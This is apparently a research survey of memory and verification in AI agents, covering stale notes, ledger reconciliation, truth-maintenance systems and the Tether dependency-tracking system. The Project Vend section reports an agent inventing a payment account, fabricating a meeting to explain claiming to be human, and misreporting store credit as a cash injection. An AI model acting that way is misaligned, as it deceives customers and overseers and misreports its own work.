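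With a memory that searches old transcripts by meaning, GPT-4.1 mini received the latest value in 55 of the hardest tasks but didn't act on it in 25 of them, or 45% (95% confidence interval roughly 33% to 58%, treating the tasks as independent). The 45% is probably somewhat too high, because a human review of 100 sessions found seven in which the agent had used the value in a form the software didn't recognize. Often the prompt contained both the old and the new value, with nothing to show which was current.

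Memories that overwrite old values were more dependable than transcript search. Across three models and three domains, agents completed 30% to 95% of the hardest tasks with transcript search, 70% to 100% with a store of facts, and 80% to 100% with a summary rewritten after each session. With transcript search, GPT-4.1 mini's success in customer support ranged from 45% to 90% across three random versions of the same tasks, so a single test run could be very misleading.

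Mishra and Mishra also planted stale records in the memory. When 30% of the records were stale, success with a combination of fact store and transcript search fell by 25 points (p = 0.030 after correction for multiple tests). With the fact store alone, success fell by 20 points, but that drop was not significant after the correction. They ran this test only in customer support, with ten groups of five sessions per setting. They left for future work the question of how often agents re-check a remembered fact before acting.

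### Checking too little and too much

An agent that can check only a few notes can pick the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents received six notes and could look up the records behind two. One note said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not use it again, but a newer record had withdrawn that ban. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

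Six models looked up the record behind the ban in about one case in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated note. Redirecting one of the two checks to that record raised the number of decisions in line with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points (95% interval 68 to 80). The same change produced a gain of 62 points in ten other models. Agents nearly always followed the newer record when they saw it, so the failure was in choosing what to check.

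Showing the date of the latest record beside each note made no clear difference to what the agents checked (a change of −4 points, with an interval from −11 to +3). Their checks did change when a sentence in the prompt told them to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the possible actions. In a set of notes with three such limits, one of them outdated, adding this sentence raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The sentence directs checks to notes that could change the decision, much as the loss term does in the formula.

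The study can't show how common this failure is. Nakayashiki used only two scripted business scenarios, and in both the outdated note restricted the action that had become attractive. The neglect also depended on checks being scarce. When agents had four checks for six notes, they looked up the ban 88.7% of the time, more often than if they had chosen at random.

Checking every remembered fact can be just as harmful as never checking. Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, and compared it with agents that never checked and agents that always did.

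| Policy | ToolSandbox: harmful actions | Tasks completed | Cost of checks | AppWorld: harmful actions | Tasks completed | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 68.2% | 0 | 19.0% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 74.6% | 1.98 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| AMV-Guard | 0.0% | 73.9% | 1.22 | 7.9% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

In AppWorld, checking everything cut harmful actions by two-thirds, but it cut completed tasks by even more. AMV-Guard balanced preventing harm and completing tasks better in both environments, partly by withholding approval. In ToolSandbox, it approved an action in only 44% of cases. The AppWorld figures come from 200 runs per policy and have wide margins of error.

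A model can also distrust its memory without running any check. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full record of earlier sessions, it completed 75% of the tasks in which the refund amount had changed, while the three main models completed all of them. Opus quoted the right amount but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the trail "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a business might well want it, since a customer who keeps renegotiating a refund could be trying to cheat. The result comes from a single set of 50 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did not show the same reluctance.

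Checking a remembered fact can be worthwhile even if the check only confirms what the agent already believed. At the six-hour threshold for a $40 decision, only one check in 80 finds a stale price, but the other 79 are still worth making. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of models that re-check their own reasoning too much, labels re-checks that merely confirm a belief as unnecessary, which would be misleading for remembered facts. A better test compares the share of checks that find a change with c/L, the cost of a check divided by the loss it could prevent. If fewer than one in 80 of the checks before $40 decisions finds a change, over a large enough sample, the agent is checking too often.

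## How to reconcile notes with accounts, inventories and other records

A check can show that a remembered figure is wrong, but not why it is wrong or which other notes share the fault. To find that out, the agent or its harness has to reconcile the notes with an authoritative source. Accountants do the same with a company's books and its bank statement, and the procedure needs few changes for an agent:

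1. Name the authoritative source for each kind of fact.
2. Take a dated snapshot of the source and of the notes.
3. Match the items in one with the items in the other.
4. Explain each difference.
5. Post a correction for each error.
6. Find the notes and plans built on the error.

### Which record settles which question

A source is authoritative only for certain questions. A supplier's email is the best record of what the supplier promised, but it is not a good way to check what is in storage. The developer should decide which source to trust for each kind of question before the agent starts work. Otherwise, the agent may favor whichever record agrees with its notes.

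| Question | Authoritative source | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| How much money is in the account? | The bank's ledger | Whether a payment was justified |
| How many cans are in storage? | A physical count | Where any missing cans went |
| Has a customer paid by card? | The card processor's record | Whether the agent owes a refund |
| What did the supplier promise? | The original email | Whether the supplier kept the promise |
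| When does the job end? | The operator's instructions | Whether the operator will extend it |

The agent's notes and the record they are checked against should refer to the same moment. If a person counts the stock at noon and the agent compares the result with its notes from 18:00, the afternoon's sales will look like an error.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs a vending machine. On the evening of day 10, its notes list a bank balance of $812 and 40 cans of cola in storage. The bank's ledger shows $764, and a count finds 16 cans. The agent last reconciled its notes on day 7, so it needs to match only the transactions and stock changes since then.

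| Item | Agent's notes | Bank's ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, day 7 | $790 | $790 | Match |
| Cash deposit, day 8 | +$28 | +$28 | Match |
| Machine fees, days 8 to 10 | −$6 | −$6 | Match |
| Supplier payment, day 9 | – | −$60 | Missing from the notes |
| Card settlement, day 10 | – | +$12 | Missing from the notes |
| Balance, day 10 | $812 | $764 | Difference of $48 |

The two missing items explain the whole difference, since 812 − 60 + 12 = 764. The agent approved the supplier's $60 invoice on day 8 but never deducted it, and the payment cleared the next day. The $12 came from card sales, which the agent doesn't record because it tracks only the cash it collects.

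For the stock, the agent starts from the day 7 count of 30 cans. It subtracts the 14 it has since moved to the machine and adds 24 based on a note that reads "24 cans delivered", which gives 40. The note's pointer to the raw log leads to an email in which the supplier only promised to deliver on day 8, and there is no record that the cans arrived. Without those 24 cans, the total is 16, which matches the new count.

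The bank and stock differences are connected, since the $60 was for the same 24 cans. The agent approved the invoice because its notes listed the cans as delivered. The supplier has been paid but still owes the cans, so they were not lost or stolen.

| Correction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deduct $60 for the supplier payment of day 9 | Line in the bank's ledger |
| Add $12 for the card settlement of day 10 | Line in the bank's ledger |
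| Reverse the receipt of 24 cans | The email and the count |
| Record that the supplier owes 24 cans, already paid for | The email, the count and the bank's ledger |

The agent then has to find notes that relied on the wrong figures. One might read "enough cola until day 16, no order needed", and another "we can afford the $780 snack order". Neither mentions the delivery or the payment, so a search for those words would miss both notes. The harness needs dependency links to find them.

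An agent may keep following the old plan even with the corrected figure in its prompt, a failure that *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls state drift. In a test with 50 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% when it reasoned before answering, though the difference could be due to chance. Explicitly maintaining the current state helped on the same task.

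### Why copying the right number isn't enough

If the agent only replaced $812 with $764 and 40 with 16, its figures would be right that evening. But it would still leave supplier payments and card sales out of its notes, so the balance would soon be wrong again, and the next email about a delivery could make it add cans that haven't arrived. It would also have no record that the supplier owes it anything. To keep these errors from recurring, the developer has to change how the agent keeps its notes, for example by letting only a count or an arrival record increase the stock figure.

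Overwriting can also cause a new error. Suppose the agent changes its balance to $764 on day 10 and reads the supplier's receipt for $60 on day 11. If nothing records that the new balance already includes this payment, the agent may deduct the $60 again and arrive at $704. People also introduce errors when making corrections. In a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, Rinehart traced around 80% of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting discrepancies (cited in Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025, *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*).

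Comparing only the totals can hide errors that cancel out. If the missing card settlement had been $60 instead of $12, the notes and the bank would both have shown $812, and the agent would have found nothing wrong.

The harness should do the arithmetic in code and leave the model to interpret emails and invoices. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes the FinBalance test, in which models turn source documents into accounting entries and then produce a balance sheet. These balance sheets often differed substantially from the ones calculated from the models' own entries.

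The harness should also let the model mark a discrepancy as unexplained. A model that must account for every dollar may make up a cause, so each explanation should cite a line in one of the records. A note such as "$3 missing on day 10, cause unknown" records the problem without adding a false fact to memory.

How much other work a full reconciliation displaces depends on the business. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. One tool returns the current cash balance but not what changed it. To get accurate financial statements, the agent has to close the books, which uses up its only action for the month, so it can't raise money until the next month. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs kept the company solvent to the end. That figure doesn't separate failures caused by neglected books from those caused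 by other decisions, such as badly timed fundraising.

Looking up a balance takes much less time in the online stores that *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates. It takes 10 minutes of a 600-minute working day, while a message to suppliers takes 30. But the agent can keep only 20 notes outside its context window, so it has little room to record each pending payment separately.

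### Money and goods on the way

Two accurate records can disagree because they register the same event at different times (a timing difference). If the agent had deducted the $60 when it approved the invoice, its notes would have been $60 below the bank's figure until the payment cleared. Neither record needs correcting, but the agent should note what is pending and when it expects the records to agree.

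*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store in which every successful sale creates such a difference. When a customer orders, the store immediately buys the product from a supplier. On delivery, the sale price becomes a receivable (money owed to the store), which turns into cash up to seven days later. With normal shipping times, the cycle can take almost 12 days.

A store that starts with 2,000 yuan and fills 30 orders, buying each product for 50 yuan and selling it for 80, has 500 yuan in cash and, if nothing goes wrong, 2,400 on the way. An agent that checked only the cash would see it fall by three-quarters while the store was making a profit. MerchantBench's balance tool therefore lists cash, funds in transit and receivables separately, and another tool shows how long the receivables have been outstanding.

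Agents can mistake ordinary charges and delays for something worse. One Vending-Bench agent reported its own daily fee as a cybercrime. At the office vending machines run by Andon Labs, staff pay refunds by hand. During a supposed payment crisis there, the agent described the lack of a response as "permanent" after little more than 30 minutes.

An expected date helps an agent tell a normal delay from a possible problem. In MerchantBench, a receivable still open three days after delivery is normal, but one still open after ten days needs an explanation. The date also prevents an agent from listing 24 cans as "in transit" for weeks without checking what happened to them.

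### When the authoritative record is wrong

Reconciliation can make notes worse if the source is wrong, and stock records often are. DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008) found that 65% of nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer were inaccurate. According to Rekik and colleagues, the average error was five units per product, or 35% of the average number on the shelf.

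Rekik and colleagues found the same rate, about 65%, among some 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British grocery chain. The median error was four units where the shelf held more than the record showed, and three where it held less. Records at one US clothing retailer were better, with about 80% accurate. Customers are a major source of errors in shops, so records for a locked storeroom with few deliveries may be more accurate still. But an agent that copied its stock figures from a system like the grocer's would replace some correct notes with wrong ones.

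The most harmful error is usually a record that is too high. If the system shows 12 cartons of milk and the shelf is empty, the software won't order more. No sales can lower the count, so the error persists and the shelf stays empty. Researchers call this inventory freezing. The agent with 40 cans in its notes and 16 in storage will likewise order too late.

A physical count breaks this cycle. Rekik and colleagues used two similar city-center stores to estimate the effect of counting a whole store and found sales rose by about 11% in the first two months. The entire gain came from products whose recorded stock had been too high.

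The 11% is a rough figure because it comes from a single pair of stores, which the researchers matched with the retailer's help. DeHoratius and Raman had estimated by simulation that freezing costs about 1% of sales, which they considered a lower bound. Before a count, a team also tidies the store and returns misplaced products to their shelves, which could raise sales by itself. But tidying alone wouldn't obviously favor products with overstated records, so correcting the records probably contributed.

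An agent usually has to ask a person for a count, so counting everything takes a lot of people's time. A run of days without sales is a good reason to ask. Rekik and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Chuang and colleagues used this signal to choose when to count eight products, and sales improved. If the notes and the storage system both show 16 cans of cola but the machine has sold none for four days, the agent should ask someone to look.

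When a count contradicts the inventory system, someone should correct the system as well as the notes, or the next reconciliation will bring the error back. The count also needs a clear cut-off time. The British grocer counts most of each store after closing so that sales don't interfere.

### A simulated year of running a store

In MerchantBench, the agent can query accurate records of its money, orders and listings at any time. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two frameworks, three times each, for 365 simulated days. One framework, ReAct, is a simple loop around the store's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds tools for memory, planning, running code and writing reusable instructions. Three people with no e-commerce experience ran the same store through a dashboard.

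| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Calls to the store's tools |
|---|---|---|
| People | 217.61 | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.46 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.93 | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.89 | 7,257 |
| A program with fixed rules | 24.48 | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct | 20.66 | 815 |

The best system ended with 27.3% of what the people had, and the standard deviation across its three runs was more than half the average. Access to accurate records didn't make the agents good merchants, but most of the gap probably has little to do with bookkeeping. Many agents did less and less as the year went on, and people were better at switching to products in demand.

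Memory errors contributed to problems in some runs. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered that the task ended on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its store, with 83 days still to go. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Checking its notes against the task's instructions could have caught this, so the list of authoritative sources should include those instructions as well as records of money and stock.

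In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, when demand for each product was independent. The store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. No single ledger entry would contradict the mistaken belief, so to check it the agent would have had to compare sales of the remaining products before and after each removal. Across its three Hermes runs, Claude called the memory tool 261 times and kept dated hypotheses marked as validated or rejected. How reliable those marks are depends on how well the agent tested each hypothesis.

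Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53.3% higher with Hermes than with ReAct. This difference doesn't measure the value of better memory, because Hermes adds several other tools and the ReAct agents could also keep a memory document.

### Project Vend before and after better tools

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept notes on its balances and projected cash flow, but it lost money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without looking them up.

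The agent also made up an explanation for having claimed to be a person. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. An accurate calendar would have contradicted the note, but the set-up didn't require the agent to check one.

Andon Labs describes a later case in which an agent did not check a sale against the bank's records. The agent sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. When it later reported its finances to Andon Labs, it listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". Looking for a matching deposit in the bank's ledger would have shown that no money had come in for the sale.

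Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent received software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. The agent could also set reminders and collect payment before ordering goods. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer, more realistic waits. Weekly losses became rare.

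Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes, which is plausible because an agent that can see an item's cost should be less likely to sell below it. But Anthropic also switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, rewrote the prompts, opened shops in other cities, and added one agent as chief executive and another to design merchandise. Customers had also tired of pressing the agent for discounts. Many of these changes overlapped, and Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated.

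The shop did better later, and its results show that a shop with this set of tools can avoid most weekly losses. But without a control group, the before-and-after comparison can't show how much the record-keeping tools contributed, or whether the shop would have improved without them. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to run the same model with and without those tools over the same period, with similar customers.

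Even with better records, the agent also didn't ask for evidence. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed that a whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". The agent accepted this without proof, although it could have asked for the individual votes and counted them.

### Testing reconciliation on its own

No published experiment seems to have tested how adding or removing reconciliation alone affects an agent running a business. The nearest results come from other kinds of work.

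*StateGuard* (2026) adds a manager to a data-analysis agent. The manager keeps a structured record of the analysis and verifies which parts are still valid. On the LongDS benchmark, the agent scored 47.50 with an untrained version of this manager and 44.53 with no manager. Two simpler managers lowered the score, to 43.16 for one that kept and checked free-form notes and 40.77 for one that gave hints without keeping any record of the analysis. The structured format may have contributed as much to the better result as the checking did, and there was no external record, such as a bank account or an inventory, to check the manager's record against.

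*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) comes closer by comparing agents' memories with fresh observations. GLOVE is an add-on for existing memory systems, so tests can compare the same system with and without it. After each action, it compares the result with earlier results of the same action in the same situation. If a result that was rare or absent in the past keeps occurring, GLOVE tries the action several more times and replaces the old entries with the new results. When it can't repeat the action, it stops giving the agent the contradicted entries and waits for more evidence. Yin and Du report improvements in web navigation, planning and control tasks, and on a real robot, often from very low success rates to high ones.

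GLOVE updates what the agent expects without explaining why the old expectation failed, so it does only part of reconciliation. It suits actions that the agent can safely repeat, but an agent can't pay an invoice several times to find out whether the payment works. Checking a bank balance takes only one query, but when results are partly random, Yin and Du's formula can require many trials. For an action with two possible results, estimating each probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 220 trials.

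## How to withdraw conclusions that rest on a failed fact

An agent that finds a wrong entry can correct it at once. Conclusions already drawn from that entry are harder to find, because they often don't mention it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using agents that verify items before publishing them.

In one simulated history, a user asks an agent to verify a code library (grouse v2), the machine-learning model it uses (aspen v3), and the cryptographic key used to sign the model (onyx v4). All three pass, and the agent stores the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice revoking the key, which means nobody should trust its signatures any longer. The notice doesn't name the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

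The agent's memory still has the entry "Library grouse v2 passed verification", which was true when the agent wrote it. The library would fail verification now because the signature on its model is no longer valid. But a search for notes about grouse v2 returns the old pass and nothing about the signing key. With an ordinary memory that stores separate facts, the agent published the library without any checks.

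A source label wouldn't have prevented this, since "observed, session 1" is an accurate label for the pass. The date might raise some doubt, but it would raise the same doubt about every other pass from that session. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem either. If the prompt contains nothing about the key, it is the same whether or not the key has failed, so the model can't tell the two cases apart. It can only run the check again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

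### Truth maintenance systems

Researchers faced this problem in the 1970s, in programs that reason by explicit rules. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a component that stores each conclusion with its justification, the statements used to derive it. Every statement is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When a premise goes out, the system follows the justifications to find which conclusions have lost their support.

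For the revoked key, the retraction takes three steps:

| Step | Key onyx v4 is valid | Model aspen v3 passes | Library grouse v2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | In | In | In |
| 1. The notice arrives | **Out** | In | In |
| 2. The model's pass loses its justification | Out | **Out** | In |
| 3. The library's pass loses its justification | Out | Out | **Out** |

A conclusion that is "out" lacks a valid justification, but it may still be true. The library might pass again tomorrow if its developers sign the model with a new key. A conclusion can have several justifications, and it stays "in" as long as one of them holds. If the model had a second valid signature and either one was enough, steps 2 and 3 wouldn't happen.

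*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposed labeling each statement with the sets of basic assumptions under which it holds. The label on the library's pass would include the assumption that onyx v4 is valid. Once that assumption fails, the system can determine from the label that the pass has lost its support, without tracing the chain through the model.

De Kleer's system also limits the effect of contradictions. Suppose b follows from assumption A, d follows from assumption C, and e needs both A and C. If b and d contradict each other, A and C can't both be true. The system records A and C as a "nogood" set and removes the support for e, but b still holds under A and d under C. De Kleer designed the system for programs that compare many possible solutions at once, such as one that looks for the faulty part in an electronic circuit.

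In both designs, the reasoning program supplies the justifications. A program that applies explicit rules can do this automatically by recording each rule it uses and the facts it applies the rule to. In a conversation with an agent, the dependency may appear in a line of a build log that the user pasted, and the user may mention the failure in passing in a message about something else. A modern system therefore needs a way to obtain the links between facts and conclusions before it can use them to find which conclusions to withdraw.

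### How Tether withdraws a verdict

Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues built, has a model extract the links from the conversation when the agent verifies the library, because the document that lists the library's parts is usually in the same session. By the time the key fails, the library may not have come up for weeks.

1. After each session, a model reads the conversation and about ten related entries, then updates the store. Each verification result gets a list of the exact versions it rests on. The model may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
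2. When the notice about the key arrives, the model marks the key's own entry as failed. It doesn't have to find the library.
3. Before the agent next reads its memory, ordinary software follows the links through the whole store, including entries that the search didn't retrieve. It looks for passes that rest, directly or indirectly, on a version whose own result is failed or unsettled, or on a version with a newer release on record.
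4. The agent receives those passes marked as unsettled. It doesn't see the links or the reason for the change.

| Entry | Rests on | In the store | What the agent sees in session 29, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key onyx v4 | – | Failed | Failed |
| Model aspen v3 | onyx v4 | Passed | Unsettled |
| Library grouse v2 | aspen v3 | Passed | Unsettled |

The agent now has a reason to check the library. It does so, learns that the library fails, and holds it back.

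Following the links takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request and requires no model calls. Writing them takes more compute because it increases the tokens used for updating memory by 21%.

The rule about newer releases is deliberately cautious. It withdraws the library's pass when aspen v4 appears, even if aspen v3 is still sound. Passing a new check doesn't clear this trigger, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the result.

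Tether also treats everything on an entry's list as necessary. This suits verification, where a library fails if any of its parts fails. It is too strict for a note with two independent supports. Tether would withdraw the note when either support failed, while a system like Doyle's would keep it until both had failed.

### The FALLOUT test

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a program that generates simulated histories. The main version, FALLOUT-Mixed, has 60 worlds in software, research and manufacturing, with 24 to 33 sessions each. A language model that wasn't told the purpose of the study wrote the user's messages. An agent without memory then took part in each history once, so every memory system worked from the same conversations.

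The agent learns of each failure at least five sessions after it verified the affected objects. The user makes 720 requests, each to publish three to five objects, for a total of 2,903. The agent can query a verification tool that reports only whether an object passes. Its instructions are to reuse what is already settled in its memory and to check the rest. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna wrote the memory entries and made the decisions.

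The table separates failing objects that had failed themselves from those that depended on something that had failed (a failure upstream).

| Memory | Published although the object itself had failed | Published although something upstream had failed | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain facts | 1.2% | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 42.2% | 2.01 |
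| A-Mem | 0.8% | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.54 |

The plain-fact memory is Tether without the links, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the links. With plain facts, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects that had an upstream failure, compared with four with Tether. With Tether, it also made 37% fewer checks than when it checked everything.

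Those savings come from objects with no upstream failure. The agent with Tether ran about 0.15 checks per object on these, compared with more than 0.9 on objects with an upstream failure. A business in which most things depend on one fragile supplier would save much less.

With plain facts, the agent did worse the farther an object was from the failure. It published 55% of the failing objects one link away and 71% of those three or more links away. In many cases it saw an outdated pass and decided without checking. It published 645 of 657 such objects when the prompt contained nothing about the failed item and 199 of 318 when it contained something, so having the evidence in the prompt often wasn't enough to stop it.

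The agent was fairly safe with A-Mem and Graphiti mainly because it rarely relied on them. With either system, it checked more than four in five objects even before anything had failed. Graphiti has a particular difficulty with revocations because it stores facts as relations between two things, and "the key has been revoked" is about only one. For 56 of 240 revocations, it produced no fact about the failed item.

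The comparison with these products is not entirely even, because they have no field for a verification result and the agent may have found their notes less convincing. On a smaller set of histories, the agent was told to publish anything its memory showed as passing, without checking it first. It published 37% of the objects with an upstream failure when it used A-Mem, 26% when it used Graphiti and 12% when it used Tether.

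### Clearing everything, or showing the links

A developer could avoid links by having the software treat every earlier pass as unsettled whenever anything fails. This approach was as safe as Tether for upstream failures, with 0.3% published, but it needed 32% more checks. After a failure, the agent had to check nearly every sound object again because the software could not identify which ones the failure affected.

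FALLOUT probably understates how much an agent loses by clearing everything after a failure. Its failures come late in each history and close together, so the agent can rely on its memory for a long time before they occur. In a business that receives a notice every day, clearing everything after each one would leave the agent with almost nothing to reuse.

A narrower rule removed passes only from objects that shared a stored fact with the failed item. This worked for objects one link away, where the agent published 1.4% of those that failed. Among objects more than one link away, it published 46% to 57% of those that failed. Software that follows links therefore has to follow every link in the chain.

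Wang and colleagues also tested showing the links to the agent, leaving each pass as it was and adding the entries it rested on to the prompt. The agent ran slightly fewer checks than when the links were hidden (0.56 per object instead of 0.63), but it published 2.6% of the objects with an upstream failure instead of 0.3%. The prompts were also 55% longer. With visible links, the model has to find the failed item and trace its effect to the object in the request, whereas if the software does the tracing, the model only has to read the word "unsettled". The harness should still keep the links available outside the prompt for people investigating mistakes.

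Saving the withdrawals in memory also made things worse, with 2.0% published. The model that updates memory then read results marked as unsettled that no user or tool had reported, and in 53 cases it changed them back to passes. It also left more of the failed items themselves marked as passing. Tether avoids this by recalculating the withdrawals at every read instead of storing them. The same risk applies to any value that software derives and saves among an agent's notes.

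### What happens when the records are incomplete

Tether can only follow links that a model has written, starting from failures that a model has recorded. In the main test, gpt-6-luna recorded 99.8% of the true links, but the test made this easier because users stated each relation in the same message that asked for the verification.

In another set of 20 worlds, users sometimes stated the relations in a separate session:

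| When the user stated the relations | Links recorded | Tether: published with an upstream failure | A-Mem | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

The increase from the first row to the last is 21.5 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 43.2. Missing links clearly caused the increase. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, compared with one of 370 when the chain of links was complete.

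When the relations came first, the model wrote every link whose source was among the entries visible to it, but none of the 52 whose source wasn't. When the relations came later, the model had to add a link to an existing result, and it often stored the relation as a separate fact instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that storing links with the relations rather than the results would avoid this second problem, but they haven't tested it.

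When the relations came separately, A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether because the agent checked nearly everything when using them. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

Long chains are especially vulnerable to missing links. If each link has a probability p of being missing, a chain of d links is complete with probability (1 − p)ᵈ, and it breaks with probability:

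1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If 10% of links are missing, a one-link chain has a 10% chance of being broken and a three-link chain has a 27% chance. When the researchers deleted 10% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 10.5% of the objects that had an upstream failure.

The quality of the model that writes the memory matters just as much. In this test, the same model wrote the entries and acted on them.

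| Model | Plain facts: upstream failure | Tether: upstream failure | Plain facts: the object itself failed | Tether: the object itself failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 61.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8% | 11.4% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 77.6% | 30.1% | 8.8% | 24.4% |

Tether reduced the harm from upstream failures with every model, but with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it nearly tripled the share of directly failed objects that the agent published. That model did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna.

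Even with gpt-6-luna, all the remaining errors in the main test came from notices that the user mentioned in passing, and none from notices that the user had asked the agent to confirm. A user would forward a notice with "FYI" while asking for something else, and the model would record the request but leave the failed item marked as passing. A harness could therefore run a separate model call on each message to look only for failures, though nobody seems to have tested this with Tether.

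In a replay of 24 real security advisories for Go libraries, Tether helped when the user forwarded an advisory and asked for new checks. The agent published none of the objects with an upstream failure when using Tether, compared with 62% when using plain facts. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both memories usually missed it because it gave a range of version numbers instead of listing each affected version. The agent then published about two-thirds of the directly affected versions with either memory.

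Tether still blocked every object further down the chain in those cases, but only because a newer release was already on record and triggered the cautious rule. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of them.

Apart from these advisories, the histories are simulated, and a document states every dependency explicitly. This is a serious limitation for an agent that keeps notes on its own reasoning. In the vending machine example, the belief that the restocking system was faulty rested on a guess that the cola had arrived. No build log or invoice would record that link, so the model would have to recognize that it had used the guess, which FALLOUT doesn't test.

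### What three other systems take as given

Three other recent systems also withdraw conclusions when their support fails, but they start with more information than Tether does.

| System | Where the links come from | How it learns what failed | What happens to the dependent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | A model extracts them from conversations | A model extracts it from conversations and tool results | The agent sees them as unsettled |
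| PACMI | The benchmark's creators supply them | A model compares new evidence with old entries | They are marked for verification or kept only as history |
| MemTX | The agent declares them when it writes | Someone revokes an entry, or a group of writes is aborted | Treatment depends on the type of entry |
| MemoRepair | The system assumes a complete set | An event names the failed entry | All are withdrawn, then some are rebuilt |

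Published scores for the four aren't comparable because each team used a different test. Wang and colleagues left MemTX and MemoRepair out of their comparison because conversations don't supply the declared links and failure reports that both require. Tether, PACMI and MemTX share three authors, so the evidence for them is not fully independent.

**PACMI** (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions than Tether by giving each entry one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. If new evidence shows that a hotel is sold out, the old memory about the hotel becomes superseded, a claim that rested on it needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. The system keeps the original text, so the agent can still answer questions about what it believed before.

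On 300 questions, PACMI made three errors, compared with 29 for a system modeled on A-Mem. Following the links may not explain much of this difference. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question raised errors much more, from three to 50 on the 100 questions with such assumptions. This check needed up to one extra model call per question.

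The test was small, so it may understate the value of links. Each case had only six old entries and a chain of two links, and the prompt could hold five entries, so the answering model usually received the new evidence anyway. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test links extracted by a model and links with deliberate errors.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends withdrawal to actions. In its example, an agent notes, from a lookup tool, that an order qualifies for a refund. If someone later revokes that note, MemTX also revokes beliefs that rest on it and sets aside summaries and customer profiles until the agent can rebuild them. It marks reversible actions for reversal and logs irreversible ones, such as a refund already paid, as escaped harm. It also blocks irreversible actions while certain notes are provisional.

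The test had 90 scripted cases, a third of them legitimate tasks that the system should not block. MemTX was tested with five models. It succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases and came first with four of the models. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, about the same as the 77.8% of a rival system that the researchers had modified to withdraw dependent entries. Turning off that ability in MemTX reduced its success rate by about 11 percentage points. Handling each type of entry differently had almost no effect on the score.

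MemTX fails when an agent doesn't declare the link between information and its source. In one group of harder cases, the agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All five models failed every one of these cases, with MemTX and with eight rival methods. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the copied information came from, so MemTX had no link to inspect. Li and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

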